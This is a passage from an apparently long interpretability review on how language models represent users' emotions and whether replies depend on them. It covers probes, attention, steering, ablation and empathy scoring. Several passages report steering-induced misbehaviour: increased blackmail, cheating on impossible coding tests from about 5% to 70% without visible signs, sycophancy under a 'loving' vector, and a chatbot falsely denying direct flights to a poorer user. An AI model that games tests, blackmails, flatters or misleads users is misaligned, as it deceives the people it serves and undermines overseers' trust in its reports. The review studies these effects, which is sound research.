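| Angry | Sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | Valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
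| Nervous | Impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.31), irritated (0.30) |
| Loving | Grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |

The numbers are cosine similarities, which have a maximum of 1, so the overlaps are modest. Some suggest a considerate response, such as courage when the other person is afraid, but others don't, such as impatience when the other person is nervous. "Afraid" also appears further down the list for a frightened speaker, at 0.21, which could be a trace of emotional contagion.

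Across all the emotions, intense feelings in one speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the other (correlation −0.47), while pleasantness showed no such pattern (0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues caution that the dialogues may have caused some of this, because the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair.

### The search for a lasting record

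A person who gets terrible news in the morning is usually still sad at lunch, even while discussing the menu. A model might similarly keep a constant record of a speaker's feeling, whatever the speaker is talking about. Sofroniew and colleagues trained their 15-emotion probe to look for one, using five kinds of dialogue:

| What the speaker does | Probe correct |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
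| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 83% |

The 83% is weaker evidence of attribution than it seems. The probe had to pick out the speaker's feeling while the speaker was discussing somebody else's, but a preamble to each dialogue stated how the speaker felt, so the model didn't have to infer it. A language model that was given the speaker's emotion also wrote most of the dialogues, and the wording may contain traces of that emotion.

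The 39% may therefore be more informative than the higher scores. For the neutral topics, the researchers added an emotional preamble to existing dialogues that had nothing to do with emotion, so the probe couldn't identify the emotion from the dialogue's wording. It still did much better than guessing, so some information about the speaker's feeling apparently persisted through an unrelated conversation.

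The probe's strongest readings on ordinary documents picked out so little emotion that the researchers didn't accept the probe as evidence of a lasting record.

However, a direction's strongest readings can be a poor guide to what it represents. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the same method to derive 171 emotion vectors from Google's base model Gemma-2-27B. At least 52% of them peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. Gemma-2-27B is a different model, but these results suggest that judging probes by their top passages may underrate some and overrate others.

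Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for directions that represent feelings a speaker is hiding. In one of their dialogues, Cameron is privately desperate after missing out on a promotion for the third time, but tells a colleague that these things work out. The resulting directions became active when the text implied an emotion that the speaker wasn't showing, for example when somebody who had reason to be angry said "I am not angry". The researchers call this emotion deflection. The directions did not track the unspoken desperation or anger itself.

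The deflection directions were not very similar to the ordinary emotion vectors. The anger deflection direction was active during Claude's calm replies to users who insulted it, but not when users described an injustice and Claude reacted openly. The directions for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret. If Claude uses the same directions for users, they could help it notice that someone who writes "It's fine, honestly" may not be fine.

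### Recalling a feeling through attention

The researchers suggest that any lasting record of the feeling may be in a form that simple probes can't read, or in the information that attention stores about earlier tokens. If attention stores it, the model could retrieve the feeling when needed without keeping it active.

For each token *i*, attention uses the activations to compute a key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> and a value *v*<sub>*i*</sub>. The value contains information that later tokens can use, and the key determines which of them will retrieve it. The current token *t* produces a query *q*<sub>*t*</sub>, and attention returns

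Σ<sub>*i*≤*t*</sub> *a*<sub>*ti*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *a*<sub>*ti*</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> · *k*<sub>*i*</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*≤*t*</sub> exp(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> · *k*<sub>*j*</sub> / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The weights *a*<sub>*ti*</sub> add up to 1, and tokens whose keys better match the query get more weight.

In the example about the siblings, suppose that only "furious" and "relieved" matter, and that their keys encode whose feeling each word describes. If the query at "her" has a score of 4 with "furious" and 1 with "relieved", the weights are 95% and 5%, and the model retrieves mostly anger. At "him", the scores could be reversed. Neither feeling has to be active between the two mentions.

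Bollepally and colleagues found attention patterns in a small Llama model that would fit this account. The model's extra attention to emotion-related words in the user's message was concentrated in layers 10 to 15, among the layers where their probes read emotion most accurately. But they didn't test whether the model was retrieving a feeling, or whose feeling it was.

It is debatable whether this kind of recall counts as keeping track of someone. In its favour, people do something similar. You can know for months that a friend is grieving without thinking about it all day, and you show that you know by remembering when it matters. Cognitive empathy is defined here by what it does, so it shouldn't matter whether the information is constantly active or stored until needed.

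The best counterargument is that Claude might store only what the user wrote and work out the feeling again at each mention, like someone who rereads a friend's letter each time to work out how she felt. Claude would then have kept the evidence without having reached a conclusion about the feeling. The 16 scenarios can't rule this out, because they named the emotions and left nothing to work out.

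Researchers could test whether a model stores its conclusion about a person's feeling. They could give it a passage that implies the feeling, let it process a few more sentences, and then block attention to the passage. If the model still represented the feeling when the text mentioned the person again, it must have stored its conclusion in the later sentences.

Recall also needs a cue. In the scenarios, the cue was a mention of the person, but real requests often lack such a mention. A user might say that her husband died in March and, an hour later, ask for help planning Christmas dinner. A thoughtful friend would remember her grief without a reminder. Claude may well recall it too, with only "Christmas" as a cue, but the experiments don't test this. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that Claude can recall a person's stated feeling when the text mentions that person again.

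### What else models represent about people

A model may be able to track a user's stable characteristics more easily than their feelings, which change quickly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models play users with various characteristics, then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is". Probes trained on the last token identified the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

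Chen and colleagues then altered the activations to make the model treat the user as richer or poorer, for example. They asked 30 questions for each characteristic, and GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the kind of user in at least 93% of cases. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

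So a chatbot can represent facts about its user and adapt its replies to them, though not always to the user's benefit. The simulated users were probably rather stereotypical, which would make them easier to classify. The study also didn't test whether the model could separate the user from other people mentioned in the conversation. A grandmother who asks for help with her grandson's algebra homework would be a good test, because most of the clues in her message suggest a teenager.

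A small project on Gemma-2B-IT, *How do LLMs encode user attributes?*, applied a similar approach to emotion. It derived a direction from the model's activations on very sad user messages and added it to the activations on a neutral message about an afternoon of sketching. The model replied that it was unable to offer consolation for "the loss of your sketches", although the user hadn't lost any. The reply correctly treated the sadness as the user's and didn't sound sad itself, but this is a single example.

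Research on beliefs has tested the separation between self and others more thoroughly. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two seven-billion-parameter models. According to van Duijn and colleagues, linear probes suggested that the models represented the protagonist's belief separately from what a reader of the whole story knows. Altering these representations changed the models' answers, even on tasks that the probes hadn't been trained on.

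Van Duijn and colleagues also describe work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that such representations are more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. However, irrelevant details of the prompt changed the representations of other people's beliefs, while the all-knowing reader's perspective stayed fairly stable. If feelings work the same way, a model's estimate of the danger from an overdose would be more stable than its representation of the user's mistaken happiness.

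Newer models may be better at keeping the user's feelings apart from others'. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) gave models tasks that required them to act on what they and others know, not just describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks. More recent ones matched people at tracking what others know, although extra demands on the model affected this ability. Even the most advanced models failed to track their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning first. These tasks concern knowledge, so they don't show that newer models are equally good at tracking feelings.

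### Simulation or theory

The separate directions don't settle whether a model uses its own mind to model other minds, as simulation theory holds that people do, or applies general knowledge about minds, as theory-theory holds. Some of the evidence looks like simulation. While Claude processes a frightened user's message, it represents the fear along nearly the same direction it uses for the Assistant's fear during the Assistant's turn. It also uses the same machinery to predict the user's words and the Assistant's.

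The reply looks more like theory, because once the Assistant is speaking, Claude represents the user's fear along a different direction, as another person's fear that calls for a response.

But either theory could explain both findings. A theoriser would also use one general concept of fear for everybody, and a simulator would also need some way to mark a feeling as somebody else's. Simulation theory also assumes that there is a self to start from, which fits Claude poorly. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion directions reserved for the Assistant. They point out that people act from a first-person perspective from birth, while a language model first learns to write as anyone and only later takes on the role of the Assistant. If Claude simulates, it may be modelling the Assistant on other people instead of the other way round. Ackerman's finding that models track others' knowledge better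 than their own is consistent with this.

The model's errors about users' feelings would be better evidence than directions in its activations. People who rely on simulation tend to project their own state onto others, so a model that simulates should misread users as being closer to the Assistant's state than they are. Sofroniew and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked Claude how an unspecified man felt and steered it with different emotion vectors as it began to answer. With the "calm" vector, Claude described the man as leaning back comfortably, and with the "angry" vector, it described him as having clenched fists and bared teeth.

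That resembles projection, but Claude had no evidence about the man, so the steering may have suggested an answer. A proper test would be to steer the Assistant towards calm while it talks with an obviously furious user, then ask it how the user feels.

### The objection that this is only character simulation

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still object that the model is only simulating characters. The model learned about feelings by predicting stories and conversations, the sceptic would say, and it treats the user and the sympathetic Assistant as two more characters.

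Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this description but reject the "only". They argue that the model works by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to model characters also affects what it does. Their evidence includes the experiment in which steering the model towards desperation increased blackmail. This is a good reply to the claim that the representations don't matter, but it is less relevant to whether the model understands the user, who is a real person and not a character the model is playing.

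A better reply is that a model can treat someone as a character and still get that person right. A biographer who never met her subject also has only text, and readers don't conclude that she can't understand him. The standard should be whether the model bases its estimate on the evidence about this particular person and revises it when the evidence changes. Claude's response to the second mention of each person in the 16 scenarios meets a simple version of that standard.

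The objection is more serious where characters and real people differ. A character with a persistent cough is likely to be dying, while a user with one probably has a cold. Sofroniew and colleagues found similar emotion directions in stories and conversations, but a model could use the same directions in both and still assign each feeling a different probability. To test this, researchers could present the same first-person account as the opening of a novel and as a user's message, and compare the feelings the model infers in each case with what people who had sent such messages reported feeling.

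The model also has to stop tracking a character's feelings when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues note that Claude's emotion vectors represent a character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to representing Claude's own at the end. They don't report whether the vectors return to representing the *user's* feelings. A novelist who asked for a heartbreaking funeral scene may be thrilled with the result, and a model that kept the novelist's feelings apart from the characters' would not respond as if the novelist were grieving.

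## Whether replies depend on the emotion the model represents

A model might represent the novelist's delight correctly and still write a reply that doesn't depend on that representation. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the representation while the model runs and see what happens to the reply.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers mostly do this in two ways. Steering adds a direction to the activations:

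*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer, *v* is the direction, and *α* sets how hard to push. A negative *α* pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along a direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

where *d* is the direction scaled to length 1. If a token had only two activations, (3, 4), and the direction were (1, 0), steering with a strength of 2 would give (5, 4) and ablation would give (0, 4).

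Steering tests whether adding a representation is sufficient to produce an effect. If a user asked about train times and adding a direction for the user's hurt made the model console them, that direction would be sufficient for consolation. Ablation tests whether the representation is necessary for the effect. If removing the same direction stopped the model from consoling the man whose wife forgot his birthday, the direction would be necessary.

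Steering and ablation can both mislead. Steering can push activations far outside their usual range and produce behaviour that would never occur otherwise. It can also fail when the reply already scores close to the maximum. Ablation can miss copies of the same information elsewhere, or just damage the writing.

### Random directions and sensitive measures

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will change what it writes, so researchers need to compare their chosen direction with random ones of equal strength. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three models with a direction related to understanding people. This changed their replies substantially, but random directions of the same strength changed them about as much. The average similarity between steered and unsteered replies was 0.78 to 0.86 for the chosen direction and 0.79 to 0.84 for the random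 ones. When Jisun used weaker steering for the random directions, they barely changed the replies.

Researchers also need a measure sensitive enough to detect a change in empathy. If steering leaves an empathy score unchanged, the replies may be no more empathetic than before, or the score may be too crude to register the difference. Researchers can check the measure by first scoring replies that they already know differ in empathy.

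### Recognition and resonance

Jisun took unusual care with both problems. The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, Jisun derived two directions from conversations that people had scored with EPITOME, using 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring examples for each direction. The recognition direction separates replies with strong interpretations from replies with none, and the resonance direction does the same for emotional reactions. Both directions remained readable after Jisun corrected for the wording of the texts by residualising.

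However, because EPITOME scores only the reply, the recognition direction may represent something like "this reply conveys understanding", which would be the same whether the user is hurt or relieved.

Jisun steered the models on 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts, and an EPITOME classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2. Its scores for emotional reactions easily distinguished the models' ordinary replies to emotional prompts from those to neutral ones, so it was sensitive enough to test resonance. The table compares the effect of adding the resonance direction with this gap in scores.

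| Model | Rise in affective score | Natural gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

The result for Qwen is fairly convincing. The score rose steadily with the strength of the push, and it rose more than with any of 12 random directions of the same size. Adding the recognition direction did not raise it. In Llama, the effect appeared only at a layer where the direction depended more on surface wording, and it vanished at the layer Jisun had chosen after correcting for wording. In Gemma, pushing up to three times as hard did not help.

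Almost all of the increase came from the emotional prompts. This suggests that steering strengthened the model's existing reaction to the message rather than adding sympathy to every reply, although ten neutral prompts are too few to be sure.

Even in Qwen, a higher score may only mean that the replies use more emotional language. The classifier and the direction were both derived from human labels for emotional reactions, so both could respond to the same characteristic phrases. Jisun also used two language models as judges. GPT-4o's judgments also showed an effect in Qwen, but the other model's did not.

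Jisun recruited six volunteers to compare replies, but their choices don't settle whether steering made Qwen's replies more empathetic. They first compared pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, and picked the warmer reply in 23 of 42 choices. With pairs written to differ in understanding, they picked the intended reply in 21 of 47. Both results are close to guessing. The volunteers then showed no consistent preference between steered and unsteered replies from Qwen. Because they couldn't reliably identify differences that Jisun had created on purpose, their lack of preference is very weak evidence either way.

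### Can the score detect understanding?

Adding the recognition direction had no measurable effect on the cognitive score in any of the three models. This is the more important result for cognitive empathy, but Jisun rightly doesn't treat it as evidence that the direction has no effect.

To check the classifier, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply described the writer's particular experience and the other acknowledged it only in general terms. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. When Jisun tested it on 617 replies that people had scored, it never predicted the middle score, so it could miss a modest improvement in understanding.

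The language-model judges were also unreliable at rating cognitive empathy. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, they scored between 0.70 and 0.84 for affective empathy but only between −0.02 and 0.44 for cognitive empathy. Many studies use a single judge of this kind to score cognitive empathy, which makes small differences between their scores somewhat suspect.

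Ablation produced one positive result. Jisun removed the recognition direction at every layer and every token, and compared the replies with those produced after removing random directions. In Gemma, the classifier's average cognitive score was 0.11 after removing the recognition direction and 0.31 after removing random directions. The difference of 0.20 is about as large as the gap the classifier detects between the unmodified model's replies to emotional and neutral prompts.

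But the replies had also shrunk from about 100 words to 66, which left less room to convey understanding. After Jisun adjusted for length and for the prompt, the drop in the classifier's score was still 0.19. The same adjustment reduced the drop in GPT-4o's cognitive score, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 0.40 to 0.13, which could be chance. So Gemma may need this direction to write replies that convey understanding, but the evidence depends on one rather crude classifier.

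In Llama and Qwen, removing the recognition direction made no difference that Jisun could detect. These tests used only 15 prompts, so they could detect a drop of about one point out of seven but not a much smaller one.

### Directions that interfere with one another

Ha and colleagues seem to have had more success. They derived a direction for each of the three EPITOME scores in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Adding the interpretation direction raised the classifier's interpretation score by 0.16 to 0.35, depending on the model. Doubling the strength raised it by more than one point in Llama and Mistral.

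This doesn't necessarily contradict Jisun's results. Ha and colleagues derived their directions somewhat differently, and they also had GPT-5-mini score the same replies. With the smaller push, its interpretation scores changed by less than 0.1 in every model, and in Qwen they fell slightly. GPT-5-mini had given the unsteered replies an average of at least 1.75 out of 2, so the scores had little room to rise. The classifier, by contrast, gives nearly every reply either 0 or 2, so a slight change in wording can add two points at once. Neither set of scores can show how much more understanding the steered replies conveyed.

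The three directions also interfere with one another. When the researchers steered Llama towards explorations, that score rose by 0.57 but the score for emotional reactions fell by 0.225. The geometry explains some of this interference:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity across the three models |
|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.32 to −0.25 |
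| Explorations and interpretations | −0.53 to −0.45 |

The interpretation direction points partly away from the directions for emotional reactions and explorations, so adding it tends to weaken both. Those two directions are almost at right angles to each other, yet pushing towards explorations still reduced emotional reactions. Ha and colleagues suggest that the two compete for space in the reply. For example, a reply that opens with a question has less room for sympathy.

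Ha and colleagues then changed the models' empathy with prompts that told each model what sort of person it was. "You are a cynical person" lowered the emotional reactions score by as much as 0.74. Some effects were less predictable. Telling Llama that it was an empathetic person raised its emotional reactions score by 0.175 but lowered its interpretations score by 0.25. Telling it that it was a psychotherapist lowered its interpretations score by 0.27, while telling it that it was an engineer raised that score by 0.21. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so they are tentative.

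If the three directions were the main way these models control empathy, the personas should have moved the activations mostly along them. To test this, the researchers calculated

share = ‖*Ps*‖² / ‖*s*‖²

where *s* is the average change in activations that a persona causes and *Ps* is the part of *s* that the three directions can account for. The share averaged only 2.6% to 3.1%. This is still far more than chance, because three directions would account for about 0.07% of a random change among Llama's 4,096 activations. We also wouldn't expect it to be close to 100%, since a cynical person writes differently about train times as well as bereavements. But the result does suggest that a prompt can make a model much less sympathetic by changing activations that these directions miss. If steering along them fails, the model may still adapt its replies to users in some other way.

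### Detecting empathy in action

Researchers can sometimes read a direction in a model's activations much more reliably than they can use it to control the model. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied models' willingness to interrupt a task to help somebody. In one scenario, the model has to collect coins while someone nearby is being harassed.

Cadile had two language models write pairs of texts, one that put human wellbeing first and one that put efficiency first. Directions derived from 35 pairs separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly in the other 15, even after Cadile removed words such as "compassion" from the texts for one model. Steering with those directions was less reliable:

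| Model | Steering success | When pushed away from empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | Stayed coherent |
| Phi-3-mini | 61.7% | Mostly stayed coherent |
| Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4%, towards empathy only | Wrote nothing, fragments of code or "move move move move" |

Cadile compared the directions with random ones for detection but not for steering, so we don't know how many of these steering successes random directions would also have produced. The detection test was also easy, because the instructions for the two kinds of text were nearly opposites.

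This kind of empathy is closer to compassion than to cognitive empathy. A model could understand exactly how frightened the victim was and still keep collecting coins. Steering it to stop and help would change its priorities without changing what it had inferred about the victim.

### Attention to emotional words

Bollepally and colleagues looked for signs that their model used the user's emotion, but they did not intervene on the model. They found that emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention as the rest of the message, but this result depends on how they chose those tokens. They counted a token as emotion-related if its layer 11 activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for the message's labelled emotion.

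Selecting tokens this way has the advantage of including words like "forgot" that imply a feeling without naming it. But the selected tokens may differ from the others in ways unrelated to emotion. If they were mostly nouns and verbs, they might attract more attention than words like "the" in any message, whatever its subject. A fairer comparison would match each selected token with an equally informative token elsewhere in the message.

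The prompt may have contributed as well. Bollepally and colleagues asked the model to write a short reply and then rate, from 1 to 5, how emotional the user's situation was. The rating task alone could make the model attend to emotional words, whether or not those words affect its advice.

The drop in emotional alignment between message and reply is equally hard to interpret, since it could come from a good listener's calm or from indifference. The labels also describe the situation behind a whole conversation, while the model saw only the opening message. One user wrote, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." The label is "furious", presumably because something then went wrong with the cake. A cheerful reply to that message would be sensible but would score badly.

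Ablation could test whether a model answers an angry user calmly because it represents the user as angry or because it answers everyone calmly. Removing the representation of anger from the model's activations on the user's message should change the reply in the first case and make little difference in the second.

### Steering Claude with "loving"

Sofroniew and colleagues showed that emotion vectors can change what a model tells people, as well as how it sounds. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in conversations designed to test for sycophancy. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

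In one conversation, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that the user was remembering coincidences and proposed sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding," and recommended painting sunrises. With the vector subtracted, it argued for coincidence more bluntly and no longer mentioned the user's fear.

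Training can make a model more or less sycophantic, and this experiment identifies representations in the trained model that also affect sycophancy. It doesn't show that Claude uses its representation of the *user's* feelings. The "loving" reply still referred to the user's fear of the supposed gift, so Claude apparently still represented the user as afraid but responded to that fear differently.

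When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" vector in the same conversation, Claude swore, told the user that they were terrified and ordered them to see a psychiatrist at once. The steering may have made Claude's own tone frantic, or it may have made Claude represent the user as more frightened. These effects are hard to tell apart here, and the steering could easily have had both, because the model uses the same vectors for the user and the Assistant.

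| What the steering changes | Effect on the reply to the painter |
|---|---|
| The Assistant's tone | The same advice in warmer or colder words |
| The Assistant's priorities | More comfort and less honesty, or the reverse |
| What the model takes the user to feel | Advice for a proud painter instead of a frightened one |

Only the last of these would show that the model meets the condition of use.

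A reply's tone is also an unreliable sign of whether an emotion representation affected it. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, steering Claude towards "desperate" raised its rate of cheating from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest. In one example, Claude cheated under this steering but showed no visible sign of desperation. A representation of a user's fear could likewise change what a model recommends while its wording stays calm.

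### Changing only the user's feeling

Some experiments come closer to changing how a model represents its user. Chen and colleagues made a chatbot treat the user as richer or poorer, and its travel advice changed. In the small Gemma project, a model with an added sadness direction consoled a user for losing sketches the user still had. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Reichman and colleagues used their emotion directions to steer how models perceive emotion.

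The Gemma result comes closest to meeting the condition of use, but the direction came from very sad messages, many of which presumably described a loss. Adding this direction may have made the model represent a loss, and the model may then have offered condolences without representing how the user felt.

Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues suggests a more precise method, which is to attach an emotion to particular parts of the prompt and observe its effect on a later choice. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and steered it only on the words that described half of them. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 Elo points, the unit used to rank chess players. An activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered the ratings by 303 points.

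Researchers could similarly steer the model's activations only on the words of a user's message, and not on the words of the reply. Any effect on the reply would then have to come from the model's use of the altered activations.

### A decisive experiment

Suppose a user writes, "My daughter is staying in Canada for good. What should I write back?" The message doesn't show whether the user is heartbroken or delighted. A good reply might suggest how a heartbroken parent could wish her well without making her feel guilty, while a delighted parent might prefer help with the congratulations. Researchers could test whether the reply depends on which feeling the model represents.

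1. **Find a direction for the user's feeling.** They would write many pairs of messages in which the same event disappoints one user and pleases another. One parent has just repainted the daughter's old bedroom for her, while another has just put a hot tub in it. Averaging over many different events should remove the bedrooms and hot tubs and leave the feeling. The researchers would also need messages in which somebody *else* is disappointed or pleased, so that they could subtract whatever represents those emotions in general.

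2. **Set the feeling to a natural level.** On the words of the ambiguous message, they would replace the activations with

   *h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *h* · *d*)*d*

   where *d* is the direction, with length 1, and *c* is the average reading for users who really are pleased. This removes the existing reading and substitutes a typical one, which avoids the extreme pushes that can make steering results hard to trust. A second run would use the average for disappointed users.

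3. **Check that nothing else has changed.** In separate copies of the conversation, they would ask the model how the user feels, how the daughter feels and where she is living. Only the first answer should change. They would also check that the new feeling carries over to the other-speaker direction when the reply begins. If the Assistant's own emotion vectors changed too, they could repeat the experiment with those vectors held at their original levels.

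4. **Measure whether the reply fits.** Readers would see each reply beside descriptions of a heartbroken parent and a delighted one, and choose which parent it suits better. Before this, they would have to succeed with replies to messages that make the feeling obvious. The researchers would also test random directions of the same size.

If readers picked the right parent for 90% of the replies to obvious messages, 50% of those produced with random directions and 70% of those produced with the chosen direction, the intervention would have produced half the natural effect. Asking which parent a reply suits is also fairer than asking how empathetic it sounds, because a warm paragraph that would suit either parent doesn't raise the score.

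The results could separate explanations that a single empathy score would combine:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about the user's feeling changes, and the reply fits the new feeling | The reply depends on the feeling that the model attributes to the user |
| The model's answer changes, but the reply doesn't | The model can report the feeling but may not use it |
| Both parents get the same advice in a warmer tone | The intervention changed the Assistant's manner |
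| The model also gives different answers about the daughter | The intervention changed more than the user's feeling |

To test whether the represented emotion is necessary for the reply, the researchers would take the example of the parent who repainted the bedroom and change the represented emotion from disappointment to pleasure. If the reply became congratulatory, the represented emotion would have outweighed the evidence in the message. If the reply stayed consoling, the result would be less informative, because the model could have inferred the disappointment again from the words about the bedroom. The researchers could make this less likely by intervening at every layer or by blocking attention from the reply to those words.

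The same experiment could also help to separate the effects of pretraining from those of feedback tuning. Researchers could run it on both the chatbot and its base model, since a base model can continue a transcript in which somebody answers the parent. If the intervention changed the base model's replies as much as the chatbot's, the model would already have learned from human text to base replies on a person's feelings. If only the chatbot's replies changed, later training would have taught the model to base its replies on a feeling that it could already represent.
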